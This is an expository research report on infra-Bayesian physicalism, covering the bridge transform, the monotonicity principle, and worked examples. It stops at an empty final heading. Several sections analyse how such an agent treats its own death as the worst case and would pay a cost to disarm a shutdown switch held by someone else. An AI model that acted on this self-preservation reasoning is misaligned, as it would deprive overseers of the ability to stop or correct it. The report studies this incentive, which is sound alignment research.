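# Can an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent prefer that its own computation stop?

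## How infra-Bayesian physicalism decides which computations are running

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would form beliefs and choose actions if it treated itself as part of the physical world. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published it with Alexander Appel in 2021. An IBP agent holds a set of probability distributions, whereas most theories of rational choice use a single one, and it values a universe according to which computations that universe runs. In its original form, the theory obeys a monotonicity principle: if the outputs of all programs are held fixed, a universe that runs fewer of them is never better. Because an agent is itself a program, it seems that an IBP agent could never prefer that its own program stop.

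Whether it really could not depends on what "running" means, and the theory's definition of that word has some odd corners.

### An agent that has to find itself

The standard model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. On the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described that model as two channels, one for input and one for output, with no physical world. The agent receives observations and sends actions through these channels, and a fixed boundary separates it from everything else. Researchers call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

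A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted. Its hypotheses all concern what it will observe, so it cannot represent a time before it existed, or its own destruction. Kosoy says in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that questions of origin have no meaning for such an agent. Evolution explains how human reasoners came to exist, but a Cartesian agent could not even state it as an explanation of its own existence.

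The boundary also adds complexity. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, while a Cartesian hypothesis has to predict camera pixels, so the agent needs extra "bridge rules" to translate from one to the other. These rules are long and messy, which conflicts with a preference for simple hypotheses. In Kosoy's example, a towel over the agent's camera turns every pixel black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of the agent's observations, so a hypothesis on which the constants of nature change when the pixels go black adds hardly any complexity. The agent therefore has to take seriously an idea that a physicist would reject at once.

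A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the world from no particular point of view. The agent knows its own source code, and it searches the world each hypothesis describes for places where that code is running. If the code runs somewhere on a certain input, the agent should expect to see that input under that hypothesis. The agent can more or less ignore hypotheses in which its code runs nowhere. Whether the agent exists, and whether it continues to exist, therefore varies from hypothesis to hypothesis.

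### Sets of distributions and the worst case

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent handles ignorance. A Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to each event, but an infra-Bayesian agent may have uncertainty with no single probability attached, called Knightian uncertainty. It then holds a set of probability distributions, ranks none of them as likelier than the others, and plans for whichever would be worst for it.

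Kosoy and Filan discuss a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a learnable pattern and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent has considered. A Bayesian agent can assume that the odd bits are fair coin flips, but if they are not, the mistake can also disrupt its learning about the even bits. An agent that uses a set of distributions can avoid assuming anything about the odd bits, and it keeps a performance guarantee as long as the true distribution is in the set.

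The formal objects are slightly looser than probability distributions. A contribution θ on a finite set X assigns each element a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. A belief Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. For a loss function f, which gives the number the agent tries to keep low, the expected loss under Θ is

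$$\Theta(f)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_{x\in X}\theta(x)\,f(x).$$

Suppose a walk has a loss of 10 in rain and 2 in dry weather, and the agent's set allows any chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent uses the highest expected loss in the set, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Any probability that comes out of the theory is likewise an upper bound. The probability of rain is 0.6 and the probability of dry weather is 0.8, so the two add up to more than 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later paper that applies the theory to quantum physics, calls such numbers ultraprobabilities and also notes that they can sum to more than 1.

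### Computational universes, and what physics leaves open

The agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as the physical world, because it has finite computing power and does not know what most programs would output. The theory represents this mathematical uncertainty with computational universes. A computational universe y assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most members of Γ include false outputs. For example, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 63 in some members and 42 in others. Each universe also assigns outputs to programs that never halt. Kosoy explained to Filan that this does no harm because no evidence could ever bear on those outputs.

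One of the programs is the agent's own. It takes a history, meaning the sequence of actions and observations so far, and returns the next action. Each y therefore specifies a whole policy, with an action for every history the agent might face, including histories that never occur.

Φ is the set of possible physical states. Each state x in Φ describes the whole of space and time. Different hypotheses can use different Φ, so one might describe atoms and another tennis balls. A hypothesis is a belief Θ about pairs (y, x), and it is useful because it correlates y with x. For example, if someone types a program into a computer, the number on the screen is correlated with the program's true output. In this theory, that correlation is the only evidence that the program is running.

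The theory tracks such ties with a third object, α, the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. If the multiplication program returns 63 in every member of α, then something in the physical world depends on that result, and the result is a manifest fact, which loosely means that the program is running. If the program returns 63 in some members and 42 in others, nothing physical depends on the answer.

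The larger α is, the fewer programs are running. If α contains every computational universe, no program's output is manifest, so no program runs. Every output is manifest and every program runs once α has shrunk to a single universe, {y}.

The true y always belongs to α, but they carry different information. Even a program that nothing runs has an output in y. For example, y includes what the agent would do on a history it never meets, and α records whether the physical world contains any sign of what the agent would do.

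### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns a belief about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x). Kosoy explained it informally to Filan by saying that the universe runs a program when the counterfactuals for the program's different outputs look physically different. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis implies that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with "red room" as input and two possible outputs, "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand". If the physical world would look different depending on the output, the program is running on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. If the world would look the same either way, nothing in it corresponds to the agent being there.

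Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1 makes this exact. Write elΓ for the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. A contribution θ over triples belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if

$$\operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq \mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi$$

and, for every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^{\Gamma}\times\Phi})_{*}\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta .$$

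The support condition requires θ to put its weight only on triples whose true universe y is among those α leaves open. The other formula is read from right to left. We take any rule s that replaces computational universes with other ones and apply it to every triple, leaving α and x unchanged. We then use χ to delete the weight on any triple whose new y falls outside its α, and forget α. For every rule s, the result must be something the original belief Θ already allowed. This means that program outputs may change freely as long as the facts on which the physical state depends stay fixed. The theory works with contributions because the weights often no longer add up to 1 after the deletion.

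The smallest useful example has one program and one lamp. The program outputs 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}, and the physical state is "lamp on" or "lamp off". The results are derived here from Definition 1.1.

In the first case, the lamp is wired to the program so that it is on exactly when the output is 1, and the agent has total Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the program were idle, there would be weight on a triple such as (0, {0, 1}, off). The rule that turns every universe into 1 changes this triple to (1, {0, 1}, off) without deleting it. Forgetting α then leaves the pair (1, off), which the original belief excludes. This candidate therefore fails, as does every other candidate with α = {0, 1}, so the program is certainly running.

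If the wire is cut, the lamp stays off whatever the program outputs. The same rule again gives (1, off), which the belief now allows. The triple with α = {0, 1} passes, so the program might not be running.

A faulty wire gives an intermediate result. For example, the lamp might be on with probability 1/4 when the output is 0 and 3/4 when it is 1. Weight on α = {0, 1} has to fit under both distributions, whichever output the rule s moves it to. The smaller of the two probabilities is 1/4 for "off" and 1/4 for "on", so at most 1/2 of the weight can go to "the program is idle". This is the overlap between the distributions, in line with Kosoy's remark to Filan that the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs the program.

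The definition does not count copies. If two computers run the agent on the same history, that history's output is manifest, just as it would be with one computer. Kosoy thinks the number of copies is not well defined anyway. It is hard to say how many copies run on a machine that computes each byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires, even if two servers seem to run two. Copies with different histories do count separately, because they are in effect the same program run on different inputs.

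*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remarks that the definition's use of every possible rule s "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". Each computational universe is structured as a list of programs with their outputs, and an arbitrary reshuffling of Γ need not preserve that structure. The paper adds that its results might still hold if the definition changed, because they mostly require only that, for any two universes, some rule takes the first to the second. The conservative bridge transform, a later revision from 2025, changes a different feature of the definition.

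### Why one probability distribution is not enough

If the agent held ordinary probabilities about program outputs instead of sets of probability distributions, the bridge transform could no longer distinguish running programs from idle ones.

In the example of the lamp with the cut wire, suppose the agent believes that the program outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and that the lamp is off either way. Nothing physical depends on the program, so the theory should ideally allow the program to be certainly idle. But if all the weight is on α = {0, 1}, which represents "idle", the rule that turns every universe into 0 moves the whole weight of 1 to (0, off), where the belief allows only 1/2. At most half the weight can therefore go to "idle". If the agent is certain of the output, none can, and the program counts as running outright. An agent certain of the value of 2 + 2 would thus have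 to conclude that the universe is running that computation, whatever the universe contained.

The cap gets much tighter with more programs. Under any single distribution, the probability that physics leaves m or more computational universes open is at most 1/m. The proof, worked out for this report, applies the rule that sends everything to c, for each universe c. The weight that survives is the weight on all triples whose α contains c, and it cannot exceed the probability of c. Summing these inequalities over all c counts a triple whose α has m members m times, and the total is at most 1. Ten yes-or-no programs that are wholly independent of physics would leave 1,024 universes open, so an agent with one distribution can give that situation a probability of at most 1 in 1,024.

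Knightian uncertainty removes the cap because the agent's set of beliefs contains both "the output is surely 0" and "the output is surely 1". Whichever universe a rule pushes weight onto, the set always has a belief that can accommodate it. When the program is the agent's own, this means the agent must not assign probabilities to its future choices. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives its model agent complete Knightian uncertainty over its own policy and definite physical predictions for each policy it might have. The paper describes this as a representation of "free will".

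### How the agent scores a policy

The loss function of an IBP agent, L(y, α), depends on the program outputs and the manifest facts, but not on the physical state x. Kosoy calls this stance computationalist, and many people will dislike its consequences. A person in pain matters to the agent as a computation that the universe runs. An agent that wants paperclips has to pick a model of physics in which paperclips make sense and then want the universe to run computations of that model with many paperclips in them, so a simulated paperclip is as good to it as a steel one. Filan asked Kosoy whether the agent could tell a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one, and she agreed that its loss function could not really do so.

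A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every history. To score one, the agent applies the bridge transform to each of its hypotheses, discards the physical states, and averages the results by the prior probability of each hypothesis. Call the outcome B. It then keeps only the contributions consistent with following π and takes the worst expected loss among them:

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)=\max\Big\{\sum_{(y,\alpha)}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)\;:\;\theta\in B,\ \operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq C^{\pi}\Big\}.$$

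Here $C^{\pi}$ is the set of pairs (y, α) that count as consistent with π. The agent prefers the policy with the lowest score.

This step would also fail if the agent used a single probability distribution. If the agent gave a policy a 1% chance of being its own, keeping only the cases consistent with that policy would leave 1% of the weight. With nonnegative losses, the policy's score could then be at most 1% of the greatest possible loss. Any sufficiently unlikely policy would therefore appear to have a very low loss, however bad its outcomes. When the agent instead has total Knightian uncertainty about its policy, the set contains full-weight contributions for every policy, so the agent can compare policies fairly.

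The naive definition of "consistent with π" requires the agent's program, in y, to output π(h) on every history h. Kosoy told Filan that an agent using this definition could never learn. It might wake with memories and have no way to know whether the remembered events happened or someone had started a simulation of it with those memories already in place. Since it would be responsible for what it did in both cases, it could not rely on its memory in either.

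For a given pair (y, α), Definition 1.5 narrows the agent's responsibility to its actions on histories h that meet two conditions. First, for every earlier point g in h, the program's output on g must be the action h records there, according to every member of α. Second, any results h contains from the external computer on which the theory lets the agent run programs must be correct according to y. The pair belongs to $C^{\pi}$ if the program's output in y equals π(h) on every history h that meets both conditions.

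So the agent is responsible for a history only when the universe has run the agent's program through every earlier step. It is not responsible for a simulation that begins in the middle, with a past that nothing ever ran, or for one in which it remembers doing something it would not have done. Sleep and anaesthesia don't remove its responsibility, because the program's input is only a sequence of actions and observations. If the sequence resumes where it left off, it contains no record of the gap.

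Only the steps before the action on h need to be manifest, so the agent remains responsible for one action beyond the last one the universe ran, even though nothing carries that action out. Kosoy and Appel presented this definition as tentative. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls its version of these counterfactuals "fair" and mostly uses the naive ones because they are simpler. The choice changes particular expected losses, but the paper's theorems hold either way.

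### What it means for the agent to have stopped

This report combines the published definitions into a precise condition for stopping. An agent has stopped after history h when, for every longer history that begins with h, the members of α disagree about what the agent's program outputs. Nothing in the physical world then depends on what the agent would do after h. A stopped agent differs from one that never existed because its actions up to and including h are manifest.

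Adding a switch to the lamp illustrates the condition. This example is also worked out here. The agent first chooses "stay" or "off". If it stays, it then chooses 0 or 1, and the lamp displays that choice. If it chooses "off", the lamp goes dead and nothing further depends on the program. A computational universe now has three entries, each with two possible values: the first choice, the output after "stay", and the output after "off". There are therefore eight universes.

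If the lamp displays 0, the largest α that the bridge transform admits has two members. They agree on "stay" and on the 0 that followed, and differ only on what the agent would have done after "off", so the agent is still running after its first choice. If the lamp is dead, the largest α has four members. They all agree on "off" but together cover every combination of later outputs, which leaves both later histories open, so the agent has stopped.

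The condition is strict about place and time because x describes the entire physical history. An agent that pauses for a century and then resumes has therefore not stopped, and neither has an agent whose hardware is destroyed if a computer in another galaxy runs the same program on a later history. The condition is lenient in requiring only disagreement, which can be partial. If the program has three possible actions and physics rules out one, the members of α still disagree, so the output is not manifest even though the physical world contains some information about it.

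When the lamp is dead, the triple with the four-member α passes the test in Definition 1.1, and so does every triple with the same y and a smaller α that still contains y. The smallest such α is {y}, for which the agent runs on every history and the lamp is still dead.

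## Why the theory treats fewer running computations as never better

The dead lamp is an instance of a general rule. Kosoy and Appel proved that if the bridge transform admits a possibility, it also admits that possibility with more facts manifest. An agent that plans for the worst must therefore always allow for more computations running somewhere. The monotonicity principle follows from this one-sided uncertainty, not from a preference for existence written into the theory.

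### No program is ever certainly idle

The general result is Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.4. It compares triples (y, α, x) that share the same program outputs y and the same physical state x, and it places one triple below another if its α is smaller. Since a smaller α means more manifest facts, moving down means that more is running. The proposition states that if we take any contribution in Br(Θ) and shift some of its weight to lower triples, or delete some of it, the result still belongs to Br(Θ). To put this formally, write η ⪯ θ when η gives an expected value no higher than θ does for every nonnegative function that never falls as α grows. Then

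$$\theta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)\ \text{ and }\ \eta\preceq\theta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\eta\in\mathrm{Br}(\Theta).$$

The proof is in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the first of two appendices to the original paper. It begins by rewriting the definition of the transform as a list of inequalities. Apart from the support condition, a contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when, for every rule s that replaces computational universes with others and every function g with values between 0 and 1,

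$$\sum_{y,\alpha,x}\theta(y,\alpha,x)\;\mathbf 1[s(y)\in\alpha]\;g(s(y),x)\;\le\;\Theta(g).$$

The left side measures what remains of θ after the rule and the deletion step. If α shrinks, it may no longer contain s(y), in which case that term falls from g to 0, and no term can rise. Moving weight to a smaller α therefore lowers the left side or leaves it unchanged. The right side does not change, so a contribution that passed the test still passes.

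If a belief allows the pair (y, x), the triple with α = {y} always passes the test. Any rule that changes y deletes all the weight on that triple, and a rule that leaves y alone gives back (y, x), which the belief already allows. So for every allowed pair, the transform admits a triple in which the universe runs every program. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which renamed this version the liberal bridge transform, also notes that every belief the transform produces includes the possibility that every computation is running.

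In the previous section's lamp example, the ultraprobability that the program is idle varied with the state of the wire, but the ultraprobability that it is running is 1 whether the wire is sound, faulty or cut. (The value of 1 is our own calculation and follows directly from the case α = {y}.) An agent can thus learn for certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel defend this asymmetry by arguing that a closer look at the world might always reveal small-scale features that depend on further computations.

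### What happens to a loss function that penalises running

These beliefs affect the agent's preferences because it scores each policy by the worst case in its set of beliefs, and that set always contains cases where more computations are running.

Let f be any loss function of y and α, and define a second function from it:

$$f_{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max\{\,f(y,\alpha')\;:\;y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha\,\}.$$

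This is the highest loss to be found among all cases with the same program outputs and at least as much running. It never falls as α grows, because a larger α has more subsets to search. Proposition 3.1 states that for any belief Θ with the closure property just described,

$$\Theta(f)=\Theta(f_{\max}).$$

Kosoy (2021) proves this in the second appendix of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. She starts with the contribution in Θ that maximizes the expected loss under f_max. Wherever it has weight on a pair (y, α), she moves that weight down to the smaller α′ at which f reaches its maximum. Closure guarantees that the new contribution is also in Θ, and its expected loss under f equals the original's expected loss under f_max. So Θ(f) is at least Θ(f_max), and since f never exceeds f_max, the two are equal.

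A designer can therefore write down a loss function that goes up when more programs run. But every belief that the transform produces gives that function the same score as its monotone version, so the agent behaves exactly as if it had the monotone version. (Discarding the physical states and averaging over hypotheses, the two steps between the transform and the score, both preserve the closure.) Kosoy and Appel conclude that we "might as well" require the loss never to fall when fewer facts are manifest, and they call this requirement the monotonicity principle. Ogren uses the same name for the closure property of the transform, which is a fact about beliefs and leads, through Proposition 3.1, to Kosoy and Appel's constraint on values.

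If we delete the requirement on loss functions but keep the transform, the agent makes all the same choices. The principle therefore cannot simply be dropped, as an axiom about what agents should want could be.

### A switch that works nine times out of ten

A shutdown switch gives the abstract result some numbers. Suppose that the switch succeeds with probability 0.9, and let a single program with output 0 or 1 stand for the agent's next step. If the switch succeeds, a screen stays dark whatever the program would have output. If it fails, the step runs and the screen displays the output. The physical predictions are then

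- for output 0: dark with probability 0.9, "0" with probability 0.1;
- for output 1: dark with probability 0.9, "1" with probability 0.1.

Proposition 2.6 covers every case of this kind, in which there is one yes-or-no program, total Knightian uncertainty about its output, and a definite physical distribution φ for each output. It gives the ultraprobability that the program is idle as

$$1-d_{TV}(\varphi(0),\varphi(1)),$$

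where d_TV is the total variation distance, the share of the weight that we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here that share is 0.1, so the answer is 0.9.

As with the faulty wire, the weight on "idle" cannot exceed the overlap of the two distributions. The proof also gives a contribution that reaches this limit. In this example, that contribution puts 0.9 on "idle, with a dark screen" and 0.1 on "running, with the output on display", and it passes the test for every rule.

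An agent that loses 1 if its next step does not run therefore has a loss of 0.9. Its loss function is already monotone, so applying f_max doesn't change it. Without a switch its loss would be 0, so it would accept any other loss below 0.9 to have the switch disarmed. The agent resists a reliable switch more strongly than an unreliable one, because its loss is 0.99 if the switch works with probability 0.99 and only 0.5 if the switch works half the time.

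If the loss is reversed, so that the agent loses 1 when the step runs, the score is 1, rather than the 0.1 we might expect from the chance that the switch fails. We calculated this score ourselves, and a single contribution is enough to show it. That contribution puts 0.9 on "output 0, α = {0}, dark screen" and 0.1 on "output 0, α = {0}, screen shows 0". It passes the test because its physical predictions are right for output 0 and every α in it has a single member. The program runs in both cases, so the agent incurs the full loss. Using f_max gives the same score. It equals 1 everywhere, because every case in which the step is idle has a case below it in which the step runs and the loss is 1.

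This calculation does not depend on how reliable the switch is. The second agent scores 1 whether the switch works 99% of the time, works half the time, or is absent.

So the second agent is indifferent to the switch. It does not resist shutdown, and it has no reason to press the switch or break it. If we add a penalty of 0.01 for the effort of pressing, the agent scores 1.01 if it presses and 1 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone. A similar penalty for the effort of sabotage would deter it from breaking the switch. A designer who penalises an agent for running, to make it want to stop, gets an agent that is indifferent to stopping.

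### Red rooms and green rooms

One reader of the theory supposed that the principle sets a baseline, to which the agent then adds its own values. Kosoy replied that it is only an inequality and gave an example with two possible experiences. A selfish agent without memory can find itself in a red room or in a green room, and nothing else can happen to it. Let R be the program "the agent decides what to do on seeing red" and G the same for green. Roughly speaking, the universe may run neither program, only R, only G, or both. The principle then requires four inequalities:

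$$L(\alpha_\varnothing)\ge L(\alpha_R),\qquad L(\alpha_\varnothing)\ge L(\alpha_G),$$
$$L(\alpha_R)\ge L(\alpha_{RG}),\qquad L(\alpha_G)\ge L(\alpha_{RG}).$$

Running neither program must be the worst case and running both must be the best, with ties allowed. The principle does not rank "only red" against "only green", so an agent may prefer red rooms to green ones by any amount, provided that it never ranks a green room below no room at all, or a red and a green room together below a red room alone.

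To see what happens to an agent that does mind, we can give it invented losses that break the rules and compute f_max.

| What the universe runs | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | 9 |
| only red | 1 | 6 |
| only green | 9 | 9 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

As written, this agent's preferences rank seeing nothing above seeing green, and seeing red alone above seeing both red and green. In its behaviour, both preferences become ties. The agent still prefers that there be a red room somewhere, but less strongly, since red alone is now better than nothing by 3 points instead of 4. It still dislikes green rooms but cannot act on that dislike, because wherever green is absent, the worst-case evaluation adds it back.

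Kosoy added that the list of four possibilities is a simplification, since programs can be entangled. If both programs output 0, the physical world might record only that their outputs agree. Then α contains the universe in which both give 0 and the universe in which both give 1. Neither program is running in the full sense, but something physical depends on the pair. By the definition of the order, this case must be at least as good as running neither program and no better than running both. The principle does not rank it against "only red" or "only green", because neither case's α contains the other's. More complicated worlds have many unranked pairs of cases, and the principle allows the agent any preference between the two cases in each pair.

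### A loss function for a selfish agent

The four inequalities constrain a loss function but don't specify one. Kosoy and Appel define one for a selfish agent in Definition 3.1. They start from an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d), which assigns a number to each destiny d, a complete sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed time horizon. They then have to turn L into a loss for a universe that might contain several copies of the agent, one copy that does not last to the horizon, or no copies.

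A history together with the action that follows it counts as experienced when the history meets the two conditions of Definition 1.5 and α also fixes that last action. If X is the set of experienced histories, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{ha\in X}\;\max_{d\,\sqsupseteq\,ha}L(d).$$

For each experienced history ha, the inner maximum is the highest loss among all complete lives that begin with ha. The outer minimum is the lowest of these values over all experienced histories. The best-off copy therefore determines the loss, and if its life ends early, the loss is calculated as if the rest had gone as badly as possible.

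In the following example, also constructed for this report, an agent presses a start button and then visits two rooms, one after the other. Each red room adds 1 to its loss and each green room adds 4, so the four complete lives have losses of 2, 5, 5 and 8. The middle column lists the worst completion of each history experienced.

| What the universe runs | Worst completions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
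| the start, then nothing | 8 | 8 |
| red, then nothing | 8, 5 | 5 |
| green, then nothing | 8, 8 | 8 |
| red, then red | 8, 5, 2 | 2 |
| red, then green | 8, 5, 5 | 5 |
| green, then red | 8, 8, 5 | 5 |
| green, then green | 8, 8, 8 | 8 |
| two copies: red–red and green–green | 8, 5, 2, 8, 8 | 2 |

An agent that stops after a red room has a loss of 5, the same as if it had gone on to a green one. Stopping is exactly as bad as the worst way of continuing, so it is never better than continuing. Earlier rooms still count, though. An agent that stops after red is better off than one that stops after green, because even the worst completion of its life includes one good room.

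In the last row, a copy that spends its whole life in green rooms adds nothing to the loss as long as another copy is in red ones. Adding the other copy to the green–green one lowers the loss from 8 to 2, while adding the green–green copy to the other leaves it at 2.

If the agent never runs, the minimum is over an empty set, so the formula doesn't define a loss. We have to choose a value by convention, and the monotonicity principle requires it to be at least as high as the loss in any case where the agent does run and the program outputs are the same.

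Kosoy's proof of a later result, Corollary 4.3, shows why this loss obeys the principle. As α grows, its members differ on more of the agent's outputs, so fewer histories count as experienced. The minimum is then taken over fewer histories, so it cannot fall. The agent is also responsible for fewer of its actions, so more pairs (y, α) count as consistent with any given policy, which cannot lower the worst case.

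This second effect requires a small correction to f_max, worked out here for nonnegative losses. When the agent scores a policy, the maximum is taken only over the cases with more computations running that are consistent with that policy. The second agent's score in the switch example is still 1, because the worst case can use a y that follows the policy on every history, and (y, α) is then consistent with the policy however much is running.

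Corollary 4.3 is a check that the definition gives sensible answers where we already know them. It concerns an ordinary Cartesian environment, in which the agent lives to the horizon and what it observes depends only on what it has actually done. If we translate this environment into a physicalist hypothesis, apply the bridge transform, and score a policy with L_phys, we get exactly the worst-case expected loss that the Cartesian theory gives. The harsh treatment of unfinished lives doesn't affect this result, because the agent always lives to the horizon.

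If the worst-off copy determined the loss instead of the best-off copy, the agent's beliefs about physics would make no difference to its choices. The transform always allows the case α = {y}, in which the universe runs the agent on every history compatible with its policy, including the most miserable, so every policy would receive the loss of the worst life compatible with it. This argument is not in the published papers, but it indicates that the transform leaves few alternatives to using the best-off copy. Kosoy mentioned one alternative, a loss built as a sum over programs, in which each running program can only make things better. She preferred the minimum loss as the less extreme choice.

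### Death as the worst case

Kosoy and Appel say that Definition 3.1 is somewhat arbitrary but that the monotonicity principle is not. Any selfish agent, meaning one whose loss depends on y and α only through the histories it experiences, must count death as the worst outcome for fixed y. By death they mean that the program's later behaviour has no effect on the state of the universe. Creating more copies of such an agent can never make things worse by the agent's own standards.

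They extend both conclusions to agents that care about something other than themselves. Their example is an agent that wants gliders, the small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by a fixed rule. This agent's loss has the same form as the selfish agent's. For each finite region of the grid's history that the universe computes, they fill in the rest of the history in the worst possible way and calculate the loss. The agent's loss is the lowest of these. The destruction of everything that matters corresponds to the selfish agent's death, and an extra copy of the important part of the world corresponds to an extra copy of that agent. In Kosoy's summary, the total destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and no extra, causally disconnected world can be a net negative.

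The original paper's only remark on shutdown is that the result weighs against getting a selfish agent to shut down. The two-room example shows the size of this effect. Suppose the agent has just left a red room, someone else holds the switch, and the next room will be red with a known probability q. If the agent continues, its expected loss is 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q. If the switch stops it, its loss is 5. It would therefore accept up to 3q in additional loss to keep running, and it is indifferent only if a second red room is impossible. Someone else holds the switch in this calculation because the principle compares only universes in which every program, including the agent's, has the same outputs.

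## The case for accepting the principle

Many people have preferences that the monotonicity principle forbids. People in severe pain sometimes wish to die, and people in no pain can describe a world so miserable that an empty one would be better. Filan raised the problem with Kosoy by describing two programs, one of a man enjoying his life and one of a person who wishes he did not exist. An IBP agent cannot welcome the happy man and object to the unhappy one. Kosoy agreed, and called the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

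Kosoy and Appel had already discussed the conflict in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They were unsure what to make of it and offered four possibilities, roughly from the most plausible to the least:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe might describe humans better.
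2. Something is wrong with the formalism. Keeping only the maximal points of the bridge transform would be a cheap way out, though probably at some cost to the agent's ability to learn.
3. No agent can be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a wish to die may be a belief that something follows.
4. The principle is correct, and we should endorse its odd consequences.

Only the suggestion that the formalism is wrong would exempt ideal agents from the principle. If humans are imperfect physicalists, the principle still applies to an ideal agent, and our preferences are not evidence against it. The afterlife reading and outright endorsement apply the principle to humans as well, and Kosoy and Appel ranked them last.

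### Why an ideal agent might be bound by it

The best argument for the principle is that a closer look at the world might reveal further computations, which is the reason already given for never ruling them out. Kosoy and Appel call the move to a finer description "refinement", and Kosoy told Filan that an IBP agent is always looking for refinements that would help it reduce its loss. The agent can never be sure that it has found the last one. For all it knows, something below the level of quantum fields encodes a great many suffering people.

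This report extends the example of the lamp with the cut wire to show how this leads to the principle. If the description includes only the lamp, the program may be idle or running. Suppose a finer description also includes a speck of dust, which lies to the left of the lamp if the output is 0 and to the right if it is 1. Under this description, the program is certainly running. The agent has ruled out "idle" and kept "running", so learning more has only narrowed its beliefs.

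If the agent had first been certain that the program was idle, the speck of dust would have forced it to restore a possibility it had already excluded. According to Kosoy and Appel, a theory cannot both let agents be certain that a program isn't running and guarantee that a closer look at the world never overturns what they concluded from a rougher one. They chose the guarantee, and the principle follows from it for an agent that plans for the worst.

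So someone who rejects the principle for ideal agents has to reject either the guarantee or planning for the worst, and there are arguments for each. The value of the guarantee is still unsettled. In a 2023 exchange, Kosoy conjectured that these properties of refinement are important for learning, but wrote that nobody yet knew whether they were necessary.

The argument also isn't enough to support the fourth response. It shows that an agent can't act on its dislike of a computation, but it doesn't show that the computation isn't bad. An agent in this position could consistently regard its indifference as a misfortune that results from never being able to check. To endorse the consequences of the principle, we also have to claim that the dislike was a mistake.

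Kosoy reviewed the paper about a year after it came out. She called the apparent contradiction between the principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, and said that every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". But she had found no new problems, and IBP remained her best guess about naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. It was also her best guess about a more ambitious conjecture, that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge on one type. She had since built PreDCA, an alignment protocol that depends on IBP, and considered it the most promising direction she knew of.

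If the conjecture is true, and the minds converge on IBP in its 2021 form, then the principle applies to every sufficiently advanced mind. But the review gives reasons for confidence in the framework as a whole, and Kosoy singles out the principle as a difficulty, so a mind might converge on the rest of IBP without accepting it. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* described the requirement as the earlier version's biggest limitation.

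### Endorsing the consequences

The main attempt to make the consequences easier to accept assumes that the universe can run only so many computations. In a comment thread that begins *Could you explain what the monotonicity principle is*, Kosoy listed several ways of reconciling the theory with human preferences, from "boring" to "weird". One of the weirder ones is that the universe is effectively finite because of the way it expands. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, an essay from April 2023, reports that she sometimes concludes from considerations of this kind that an AI that obeyed the principle still wouldn't create much suffering, because the suffering would take the place of happiness it could have created.

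Suppose the universe has room for 12 lives, and the agent's loss falls by 1 for every happy life. The principle doesn't let a miserable life raise the loss, so at worst it leaves the loss unchanged. But if happy lives could fill all 12 places, each miserable life makes the loss 1 higher than it would be with a happy life in its place. The agent therefore avoids creating miserable lives, and an outside observer might not notice that it is indifferent to misery itself.

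The protection fails when misery helps to produce happiness. Suppose a happy life takes up three places on its own, but only one if it is paired with a miserable life, which also takes up one. The 12 places can then hold either four happy lives, or six happy and six miserable ones. Our agent chooses the six and six. Someone who counted a miserable life as being as bad as a happy one is good would score that outcome at 0 and the other at 4. A comment under the essay raises a similar case, in which some people suffer so that others can have new kinds of good experience. The commenter guessed that a large enough penalty on suffering would prevent this, but the principle rules out any such penalty.

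It also matters that the loss in this example is a sum. Under the minimum losses that Kosoy preferred, the agent doesn't care what fills any room that the best world cannot use, because that room has no better use.

The essay argues strongly against the opportunity-cost defence, partly on the general ground that a sovereign AI, meaning one that acts on its own judgement, should not be built on debatable philosophical assumptions. Kosoy replied that she was pointing out directions for research, not calling for anybody to build such an AI, and that we are not close to the confidence such a project would need. Her reply seems right, and it makes her endorsement of the principle fairly provisional.

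### Where wishes not to exist come from

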